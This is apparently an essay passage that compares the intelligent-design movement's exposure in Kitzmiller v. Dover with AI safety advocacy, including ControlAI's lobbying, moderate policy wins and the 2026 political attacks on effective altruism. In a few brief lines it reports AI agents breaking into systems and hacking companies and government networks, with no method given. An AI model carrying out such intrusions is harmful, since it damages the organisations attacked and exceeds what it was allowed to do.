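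At trial, the board said it had wanted to improve science education and encourage critical thinking. Jones called this a "sham". The board had consulted no scientists and had overridden its own science teachers, and most of the members who voted for the policy admitted they didn't know exactly what intelligent design was. Buckingham and Bonsell had also tried to hide who donated 60 copies of *Pandas*. Jones found that board witnesses had lied under oath, and he treated the lies as further evidence of a religious purpose.

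The drafts of *Pandas* came to light because an archivist at the National Center for Science Education found a 1981 newspaper advertisement in which the book's publisher, the Foundation for Thought and Ethics, sought authors for a textbook presenting "both evolution and creation". The parents' lawyers guessed that early drafts might survive and demanded them. *Supplement to Expert Witness Report* (Forrest, 2005) compares the definitions in the drafts. The 1986 version defined "creation" to mean that forms of life "began abruptly" through an intelligent creator, with fish already having fins and scales. The 1993 version defined "intelligent design" in almost the same words.

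Jones counted about 150 uses of "creation" and related words that were systematically replaced shortly after the *Edwards* ruling. In one draft, a botched replacement turned "creationists" into "cdesign proponentsists", as Forrest recalled in the National Center for Science Education's *My Role in Kitzmiller v Dover* (2006). The publisher's president testified that "creation" had only been a placeholder. That is hard to reconcile with the suggestion of a reviewer of the 1983 draft, who wanted to add "creationist" to one paragraph so that readers would know which explanation the book preferred.

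Jones called the drafts "likely the strongest evidence" that intelligent design was a form of creationism. The drafts also showed where the ideas in *Pandas* had come from, which the Wedge Document, a fundraising plan from the late 1990s, couldn't do. Matzke pointed out in *The "Pandas" Drafts* that the book came out in 1989, seven years before the Institute founded its center.

The Wedge Document had a smaller part. Jones described it as "dramatic evidence" of intelligent design's religious nature, and he cited it again when he explained why intelligent design wasn't science. The board objected that its members had never heard of the document. Jones answered that it was evidence of what intelligent design was, whether or not the board knew about it. The parents needed evidence about the board itself to show why it had acted.

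Jones also made the document sound more extreme than it was. He wrote that the movement wanted to replace existing science with "theistic and Christian science", a phrase that doesn't appear in the text the Institute published. That text calls for a science "consonant with Christian and theistic convictions", a weaker aim, because a science can be consistent with Christianity without being Christian. Jones quoted that wording correctly in a footnote.

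The parents would very probably have won without the leak. A religious purpose was enough to defeat the policy, and the board had announced one at public meetings. In December 2025, Jones said the decision was important but not difficult and called the case a rout, according to the National Center for Science Education's *The judge in Kitzmiller v. Dover reminisces*. The Wedge Document mainly helped him reach a broader conclusion about the whole movement, which embarrassed the Institute far more than the defeat of one school board would have.

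The Institute had tried to avoid this trial. Its staff had sent Buckingham a book and videos, and two of its lawyers had briefed the board, but Forrest wrote that the Institute "wanted no part of this policy". She thought it had lost control of its agenda. It had spent years preparing legal arguments for teaching intelligent design, and then a local board with its own lawyers tested them in very unfavorable circumstances.

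### After the ruling

Education Week (2005) reported that the decision is binding only in the Middle District of Pennsylvania, though legal observers expected it to influence courts and school boards elsewhere. Forrest wrote in 2006 that the Institute was urging allies to avoid the term "intelligent design" and to propose teaching "evidence against evolution" instead. If she is right, exposure made the movement more guarded about its language, at least in schools.

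The milder language had some success in the states. According to idnews' *도버 판결 20년 지났지만 지적설계는 여전히 살아있다* (2025), a Korean news summary, the Institute's Sarah Chaffee wrote that year that ten states had adopted science standards protecting critical analysis of evolution. She also pointed to science education measures in Louisiana (2008) and Tennessee (2012). The Wedge Document had also aimed for ten states within five years, but it wanted them to teach design theory itself. Permission to criticize evolution was a much smaller gain and came years after that deadline.

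People disagree about how the movement has done overall. Why Evolution Is True's *Has the Discovery Institute changed its mission* (2023) compared the document's goals with the results and called the movement "a miserable failure". The Institute says it met or exceeded many of the five-year goals and missed others. The goal of changing opinion polls doesn't help in judging the leak's effect, because many other things affect what people think about abortion and God.

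William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design who had edited books for the publisher of *Pandas*, argues in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Twenty Years On* (2026) that the defeat helped because it made his colleagues separate research from school policy and work harder on the research. He had predicted something like this before the verdict, which gives the claim slightly more weight. But he is judging his own field, and he measures its progress partly by a list of papers that the Institute keeps. He was responding to a 2025 history by C. W. Howell, who argues that intelligent design failed as science but taught many people to distrust scientists on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. If Howell is right, a movement can lose its main argument and still have a lasting effect on public trust.

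### How far AI safety resembles intelligent design

In both cases, people with an unusual belief about the fate of humanity made a narrower argument to public institutions, and were franker with supporters than with the officials they hoped to influence. The Institute discussed God with donors and biology with school officials, much as the organizers of Open Philanthropy's fellowship described their selection criteria more fully on the EA Forum than on the official page. Both movements wanted to reach congressional staff. A suspicious senator's greatest fear is that his adviser's modest bill is also a wedge, a first step toward something he would never vote for. If the adviser hopes that a licensing agency will one day refuse every license, he has good reason to compare her with the Institute.

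But Politico's reporting on the fellows revealed no plan with phases and deadlines like the Institute's, and the old forum posts about keeping quiet on AI risk are far from being one.

Sincerity is a weaker defense than AI safety advocates might hope. Jones accepted that many leaders of intelligent design held "bona fide and deeply held beliefs", unlike the board, whose stated reasons he rejected. The leaders' sincerity didn't save their theory, because Jones was asking what kind of theory it was. The policy advisers in Washington are more like those leaders than the board, since there is good evidence that they believed their warnings about pathogens and hacking.

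The evidence is a much better defense. Intelligent design relied heavily on "irreducible complexity", the idea that some biological systems stop working if they lose any part and so couldn't have evolved gradually. The bacterial flagellum, a tiny rotary motor, was the favorite example. Biologists replied that an earlier version with fewer parts could have done another job, such as secreting proteins. Michael Behe, the biochemist who developed the argument, admitted in court that no peer-reviewed article backed by experiments or calculations gave a detailed account of how any biological system was designed.

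By contrast, real break-ins by AI agents have borne out the warnings about hacking. Advocates who relied on the weak bioweapons studies of 2023 asked for trust, much as the Discovery Institute did, but they or their funders later paid for controlled trials that could have proved them wrong.

The subject matter differs too. *Pandas* could replace "creation" with "intelligent design" and keep the definition because both terms described the same idea. Turning a paper about extinction into one about anthrax takes more than replacing a word. The bioweapons argument can be true even if the extinction argument is false, so they are separate claims. The closest parallel to the *Pandas* edits is the fellowship's change from "longtermist" to "global risks", but that wording described whom the program wanted to recruit, not the danger it warned lawmakers about.

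The Institute and Open Philanthropy could both point to their own websites to show that their motives were already public, and both were partly right. This didn't satisfy critics, who cared about what a parent or a senator had actually heard. The Institute's experience also suggests that opponents can use a private text for a long time. Forrest was quoting the Wedge Document in court six years after it leaked, and critics were still checking its goals in 2023.

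The biggest difference between the Dover case and AI safety is legal. The Establishment Clause made the Dover board's motive a reason to strike down its policy. No comparable rule applies to a bill on AI testing, which Congress may pass because it fears anthrax, China or extinction. An adviser whose motive is exposed may lose a senator's trust, and the bill may lose votes, but a court won't strike down the law because of what she believed. The Dover ruling is therefore poor evidence of how much exposure reduces trust, since the court would have struck down the policy even if everyone in the town had still trusted the board.

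The law also gave the intelligent design movement a reason for silence that AI safety advocates don't have. A school board that openly justified its biology lessons by the Book of Genesis would have lost in court at once, so it had almost nothing to gain from candor. The adviser can tell a senator that she fears extinction and still lawfully get her bill. She risks losing his good opinion, which would hurt her, but she might survive it. Her omission is therefore harder to excuse than it would be if candor meant certain defeat.

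## How openly alarmed advocates have fared against moderate ones

Some AI safety groups tell lawmakers about extinction at the first meeting, while others talk mainly about pathogens, hacking and China. Their records offer a natural but imperfect comparison between candor and moderated framing. The moderates started earlier and had more money, much of it from Open Philanthropy, whereas ControlAI, one of the candid groups, worked in four countries with fewer than 15 people (Andrea, 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*). The moderates also mostly asked American officials for testing and reporting, while ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence altogether and has had most of its success with British legislators.

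In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), Britain's AI minister told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. ControlAI also began briefing legislators around late 2024. Someone who dismissed the danger in 2023 and accepted it in 2026 may therefore have been persuaded by advances in AI rather than by campaigners.

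The two approaches even share a funder, because Open Philanthropy also supported the Center for AI Safety, which published the best-known warning about extinction.

### The openly alarmed campaigns

That warning, published on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did many leading researchers. It proposed no law, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in a speech that October, a few days before he hosted the AI Safety Summit.

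*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller, though reviewers disagreed sharply about it. The following month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The statement listed extinction among several concerns, including the loss of jobs and freedoms. Bannon and Rice could therefore support the ban for different reasons, and neither could later say that the organizers had hidden their concern about extinction.

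PauseAI holds protests to demand a moratorium on advanced AI. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people came to PauseAI's rally on 21 November 2026.

### Access to officials

Moderates fear that an adviser who opens with extinction won't get a second meeting. ControlAI has published more evidence on this than anyone else. Its campaign statement for British legislators mentions "the risk of extinction from AI" in the first sentence, then says superintelligence would threaten national security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Before the campaign had any momentum, the group showed this text to several MPs and staffers. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that they all predicted nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

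By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to legislators in person, and more than 100 legislators had signed on as supporters. The first ten were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, according to ControlAI.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) gives a later count of 125 ControlAI signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. It was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest it discloses. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. If each of 160 meetings had been with one new politician, this rate would have produced about 78 signatures, so many of the 125 probably signed without a briefing.

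lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and concludes that its recruitment was at or near the top. This is less clear if we count only members of the House of Commons, who can do more than members of the Lords or the devolved legislatures to pass a national law.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
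| People's Pledge (referendum on the European Union) | 87 | 1 year | 87 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar subject, so matching Zero Hour is still impressive. The Big Ask also asked much less of MPs, who only had to add their names to a motion. But none of the eight campaigns was about AI. We need to compare ControlAI with a group that asked the same legislators to support the same regulation but left out the sentence about extinction, and nobody seems to have run that campaign.

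We also don't know how many legislators refused to meet ControlAI, and those who accepted may have been unusually curious. ControlAI clearly got first meetings, but García Martínez counts only ten or so follow-ups among more than 150 meetings. Perhaps the group preferred to spend its time on new people, but we can't learn much from these figures about whether open alarm makes a second meeting less likely, as moderates fear.

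Candid groups have had far less access to ministers than AI companies have. lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI's warnings about extinction may have little to do with this, since a small charity that talked only about cyberattacks might not have met a minister either. In the department responsible for AI, Google and its DeepMind division had 37 meetings, while all non-industry groups together had 28.

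In Washington, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee. In Canada, its work led to parliamentary hearings at which Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, testified. Openly alarmed groups can evidently get meetings with legislators, but none has matched the kind of access moderates have had. RAND staff helped draft a president's executive order, and Horizon's fellows work inside congressional offices. The closest equivalent in Britain is ControlAI's drafting of bills for sympathetic backbenchers.

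Candid groups haven't suffered as much as moderates feared, at least since late 2024. Candor might have hurt them that much in 2021, when Open Philanthropy was setting up its fellowship. Moderates later had to explain their own access, as Horizon and RAND did after Politico's reports.

### Policies adopted and whether they lasted

Moderates have a much longer list of achievements, though later governments canceled or weakened some of them.

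| Policy | Main public argument for it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order | Weapons and cyberattacks | President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Testing and technical standards | The Trump administration kept it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute |
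| Controls on chip exports to China, 2022 | China's military | The Trump administration kept many of the controls but allowed more sales |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Transparency and incident reporting | No change of governor since, but Congress may override it |

The two institutes outlasted the reporting rules. An institute has staff, expertise and officials who find it useful, and a new government can rename it and keep the work. The reporting rules depended on an executive order, which a new president can revoke with a signature. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved a bill in June 2026 to put the American center into law. That would make the center harder for a future president to abolish. SB 53 is already protected as a statute, unless Congress passes the draft bill that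 would block such state rules.

Openly alarmed advocates share the credit for the British institute with moderates, even though its daily work is technical testing. Sunak had quoted the extinction statement before he announced the institute, and Ian Hogarth, the first chair of the taskforce that became the institute, had publicly warned about "God-like AI" months earlier.

The institute also has limited powers. A Commons committee called its work invaluable but found that it depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Ministers had no general power to halt the release of a dangerous model, and developers had no duty to report incidents. Three years of moderate argument had produced a respected institute but no law on frontier AI.

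The openly alarmed groups have not yet got a law passed. In March 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. The committee's list in November suggests that ministers still lacked this power.

In September, Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said it was the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private member's bills like Sobel's rarely become law without government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

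Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban on artificial superintelligence. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

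Openly alarmed groups have mostly asked for bans, which are harder to pass than reporting rules whatever reasons their supporters give, so we can't tell from their record whether candor itself makes a law harder to pass. A fair test would need a modest bill whose sponsors openly justified it by the risk of human extinction. Soares wanted SB 1047's supporters to make that argument, but they didn't.

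Burnham moved closer to the candid groups' language in the autumn. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), his government still could not agree in October 2026 on how far AI rules should go or which risks they should cover. On 30 November, he warned that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which it might build itself without human control. He promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also describes a new cabinet committee on AI and £500 million for testing, cyber defenses and protecting public services.

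The prime minister credited his warning to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. He read a committee of MPs part of a letter in which the institute called it "highly uncertain" how far AI could go in building better AI (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute had dropped "Safety" from its name but still raised loss of control with him. ControlAI had also briefed his office or his predecessor's, and its supporters had been pressing ministers in Parliament for a year, but nobody outside the government can say how much this mattered.

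### Public agreement

Moderates expect the public to find talk of extinction absurd or too frightening to think about. The small size of the protests gives this view some support. About two dozen people joined a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco in September 2026 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). PauseAI drew a crowd of 1,000, far fewer than the more than 300,000 people who have marched in London for Palestinians.

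People can agree with a cause without protesting for it. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5% favored fast development with little regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban and paid for the survey, so the exact figures should be read with some caution, but a large majority backed a position that policymakers in Washington treated as radical.

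The survey doesn't show that candor won these people over. Most of them had probably never heard of MIRI or ControlAI, and someone could support a delay because of jobs, privacy or a film. It also doesn't show that extinction is the best argument for recruiting them, since extinction was the least motivating of the several AI harms compared in the British trial. Andrea reports that by early 2026, ControlAI's website had helped about 30,000 people in Britain and the United States send 160,000 messages to their representatives. Because these people are a committed minority, their messages are weak evidence about everyone else.

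The moderates' fear about public opinion looks exaggerated, since loud warnings about extinction didn't make most Americans hostile to regulating AI. But moderates never depended much on public opinion, because they were trying to persuade officials. They had little need to explain themselves to voters until reporters wrote about them.

Some newer allies complicate the comparison. *Congress*, a petition for the Sanders and Casar bill, appeals to the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It comes from Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that also campaigns against new data centers. Extinction Rebellion, better known for its climate protests, helped organize a London march on 5 December for both AI regulation and a halt to new data centers. A suspicious senator could now ask whether some people who talk about extinction are really worried about water and electricity.

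### Accusations of bad faith

Critics have accused moderates of hiding something far more often than they have accused MIRI or PauseAI of it, as the argument for candor implies they would. MIRI's fear of extinction is in the title of a book, so reporters can't expose it as a secret. But the fellows' funders had to explain old application forms, and RAND had to explain its private drafts.

Openly alarmed advocates attract other accusations. The Atlantic ran Adam Becker's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book under a headline about "useful idiots", suggesting that they were unintentionally helping the AI industry, which insults their judgment rather than their honesty. Critics of the American ban also objected to its contents. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use had the traits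 the bill would outlaw. The bill's supporters can answer this kind of objection by rewriting a definition.

Speaking openly protected the AI companies much less. Their leaders signed the 2023 statement, but five months later Andrew Ng still accused large technology companies of self-interest. MIRI may have avoided this charge mainly because it sells no AI models.

ControlAI's García Martínez tells other campaigners not to change their message to please different parties, because politicians will notice and stop trusting them. The group still uses the security argument that moderates use. According to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, has worked with the group to have AI recognized as a security threat. Sobel's bill likewise defines the systems it would ban by the damage they could do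 to national security. Signatories had read about extinction first, so the group can make this argument without hiding its main concern.

ControlAI was less direct about its remedy than about its fears. The statement asked for binding regulation, although ControlAI wants a ban. García Martínez writes that, as legislators came to understand the issue, the group could "focus more directly on policy solutions", specifically a prohibition. ControlAI's aims were on its website, and many legislators evidently didn't mind, since more than 70 signed the September letter. Still, an MP who had agreed only to regulation might be annoyed to find himself in a coalition for a ban.

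### Whether radical advocates help moderate ones

Campaigners often say that a movement needs both openly alarmed and moderate advocates. A radical flank, the part of a movement with the most extreme aims or methods, might make moderates look reasonable. A senator who has just read a proposal for 20-year prison sentences might welcome a bill on incident reports, or the senator might refuse to work with either group.

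*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the second group was and kept the description of the moderate group the same. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more.

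Radical aims alone did not make moderates look better. This matters for AI because MIRI and ControlAI have more radical aims than the moderates but use similar tactics. García Martínez even advises campaigners to wear a suit. If the results carry over to AI, openly alarmed groups that brief legislators politely do little to make moderates look better, but they also have little reason to think they need to damage property.

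Extreme tactics also hurt the people who use them. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people read about different kinds of protest. Participants gave less support to movements that blocked roads or vandalized property, and their support for the cause itself also fell somewhat. A radical flank could therefore help a moderate group while making the policy they both want less popular.

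Evidence from a real protest also suggests that moderates can benefit. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protest for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth. The rise was small, and without a comparison group the researchers couldn't rule out other causes.

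These studies measured what the public thought of groups it could easily tell apart. Senators may find AI safety groups harder to tell apart, especially when the same people have funded several of them. After the attack on Sam Altman's house, a moderate group might have looked sensible by contrast, or like part of the same movement. No published experiment seems to have tested either possibility for AI.

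When Sanders and Casar announced their proposed superintelligence ban, the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, tried to benefit from looking moderate by comparison. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the two "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This let him praise their seriousness without defending the ban's prison sentences. It is too early to say whether the approach won him any votes.

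Moderate institutions may help radical advocates more than those advocates help them. On 19 November 2026, Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, led the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the House of Commons chamber. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that he warned of an existential threat, but that his examples were AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems. Some of what legislators knew about such incidents came from the AI Security Institute, which had reported one of its own.

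## Whether candor would have prevented the 2026 attacks on effective altruism

Comparing the trust an adviser loses through exposure with the trust she loses through candor makes sense only if exposure causes the backlash. Opponents might have attacked people who fear extinction regardless of what those people had said earlier. The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in September 2026 is the largest test case.

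### From Sacks's post to the White House memo

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. A month later, he attacked the whole effective altruism movement in a post on X about what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported Sacks's argument that Americans distrust AI because a few rich effective altruists paid for a campaign to frighten them. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's funding map, from which she estimated that the donors had spent more than $1 billion. He also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

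Neither figure shows that the money caused the distrust. Weiss-Blatt's total includes money for studying the risks as well as reducing them, and China and the United States differ in many other ways that could affect opinion of a new technology. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential" but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, said most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talked about.

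While he was still AI czar, Sacks also attacked Humans First, an AI safety group with conservative members. He called it a "censorship power play" and shared Jordan Schachtel's blog post "Built to Deceive", which accused effective altruists of infiltrating the right. In effect, he was calling Humans First a front group. One member, an effective altruist and political conservative, called this a misrepresentation. That member had also publicly asked other effective altruists which of his talking points might work on Trump's supporters, and a suspicious conservative could fairly quote that against him. But to show that Humans First is a front group, an accuser would need to find out who funds and directs it, and whether it hid this from its supporters.

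In July, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) made a similar charge about conservatives who oppose the AI industry. A simpler explanation is that these conservatives dislike data centers without any movement having infiltrated the right. That summer the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their own area, and that opinion on AI split along party lines much less than opinion on most subjects.

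The government's quarrel with the movement began over a contract. Futrelle (2026) reports in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that earlier in 2026, Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demand that it drop all restrictions on the use of its AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mocked the company's "defective altruism". In September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for slower AI development. Chip stocks fell after Amodei spoke of a need to "pace" AI.

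President Trump responded on 14 September by telling Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "the whole thing is a hoax", as Scribner reported, and writing online of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. The Pentagon posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Three days after Trump's remarks, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an administration campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

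The following week, a memo about the movement began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. Some later coverage called it a "White House memo", making it sound more official than it was. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser noted that Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky.

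### Two explanations and what each predicts

Advocates of candor can argue that the movement brought the attacks on itself by keeping quiet about its main fear. Once reporters found out, anyone who called the movement a conspiracy had documents to quote. Defenders of moderation can reply that the movement threatened an industry the president wanted to protect, and that he and his allies would have attacked any group that did so. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

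| | If past concealment made the charge credible | If opponents would have attacked any effective movement |
|---|---|---|
| Who the accusers attack | Mainly people who had left out their fears or their funding | Anyone who might slow AI down, including people who spoke openly |
| What they allege | That someone hid a belief, a donor or a plan | Whatever puts their audience off, including beliefs the movement publishes |
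| When they attack | Soon after an exposure | When a slowdown or new rules look likely |
| Who believes them | People of any party who learn what the movement left out | Mainly people who already side with the accusers |

The timing fits the second column much better. Politico exposed the fellows' funding in October 2023, almost three years before Trump's remarks. Those remarks came just after calls for a slowdown and a fall in chip stocks, both of which were public.

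The race with China also gave Trump an open policy reason to object. An official who sincerely believes in that race will object to a slowdown even when its supporters explain themselves frankly, and may object more because they do.

The timing of the attacks doesn't explain why anyone believed them, though. An administration might attack the movement because it was powerful and then succeed because of the old forum posts. In that case, candor would not have prevented the attack but would have made it less effective. Suppose the campaign lowered a senator's trust in his adviser by 20 points, and would have lowered it by 16 even if she had told him about extinction on her first day. Her silence would then account for only four of the 20 points.

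### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in early September because he feared that AI companies were heading toward superintelligence and gambling with humanity's survival. He said so in a post that more than 100 million people read within a day. Although he was very candid about extinction, within about a week he too faced an accusation of hiding something.

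Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked toward artificial general intelligence, objected to the popular story of Jacob Coxon as a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and grew alarmed. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argued that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement before he trained a large language model, had followed its advice to take a job at a leading company and change it from within, and had timed his exit for publicity.

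Goertzel had two main pieces of evidence about Coxon's past. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology, which has reportedly received money from two effective altruism grant funds. In 2022 he reportedly received $20,159 from a scholarship program for people interested in the long-term future, run by Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation. Goertzel took the figure from another group's reading of the foundation's filings and called it "online gossip", though he was sure the program existed.

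If the scholarship is real, it suggests that Coxon was interested in these ideas before he joined OpenAI. That affects how much weight his warning deserves, because someone who became frightened while working at the company gives us better evidence about what is happening inside it than someone who arrived frightened. So Goertzel had a fair complaint about the popular story. But a scholarship and a fellowship don't show that anyone else planned the resignation.

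Coxon had written in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt." He doesn't seem to have replied to Goertzel's essay. Goertzel thought the fear was "heartfelt" and noted that Coxon had left two months before his shares vested, a financial loss that makes a marketing motive less likely. Coxon also told Time that he hoped to keep explaining to the public what the next few years of AI would bring, so he wasn't hiding his plans.

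This case shows a gap in the advice to be candid, because Coxon told everyone what he feared, but Goertzel wanted to know who had paid for his studies. Mentioning the scholarship would have prevented the complaint that Coxon had left it out. It would not have resolved Goertzel's objection to the movement's beliefs, which he called "unpleasantly weird".

### The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*

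On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, 1,300 staff at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. In October the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, accused effective altruists of using the letter, the incident and Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown.

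In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) based this on the two nonprofits that had helped organize the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. He later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, gave money to a political committee that got most of its funds from a group financed mainly by Anthropic. Wang also noted that Anthropic was among the largest sources of donations to Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

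Hedley's history is good evidence that he has been close to the movement for years, but the rest of the evidence is weaker. Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed in 2022, so the grant came before Hedley worked at Longview, from 2024 to 2025. Adler's donation shows that he and Anthropic supported the same political committee, but they may have had separate reasons. The views of two organizers are weak evidence about 1,300 signatories, most of whom build AI for a living and may have been alarmed by what OpenAI's agents had just done.

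Hedley and Adler don't seem to have published a response to the article. Wang quotes the organizers' earlier acknowledgment of "organizational support" from both nonprofits, and Encode names its donors on its website. Somebody must have coordinated the letter, since 1,300 people at rival companies signed the same text. But the signatories stated their aim in public, and anyone could look up who had helped them. If concealment were the main cause of the attacks, this letter should have been an unlikely target.

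### What the accusers alleged

Some of the accusations concerned hidden ties. Sacks, Goertzel and Wang all based their accusations on grants or memberships that the people involved had not stressed. The charge against Humans First was entirely about concealment. These cases support the view that earlier omissions gave accusers material to use.

The memo's author, by contrast, accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and also mentioned veganism, abortion and rights for "digital minds". Effective altruists have argued about shrimp and future people on an open forum for years, so nobody had to expose these views, and more candor would have given the memo's author more of them to attack. Curi and Caputo noted that the author didn't directly tie the most inflammatory items to Amodei, so a reader had to make the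 connection.

Trump said the fear of extinction was false, and he didn't accuse anyone of hiding it either. He put it in a list of supposed hoaxes that included global warming, which climate campaigners have openly warned the public about for decades.

Partisan outlets published further versions of the accusation. Their articles are evidence of what people alleged, not that it was true. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, linked the company to the movement's most famous criminal. A Breitbart columnist, quoted by Futrelle, wrote of a "sinister globalist goal". Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) targeted METR and researchers who had once worked on disinformation, comparing them all to a "censorship industry" of "ostensibly neutral experts". Senator Cruz had similarly linked AI safety to censorship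 in 2024. Accusers keep making the same accusation against different people, some with no obvious link to effective altruism, as we would expect if they had chosen an opponent first and then looked for a charge.

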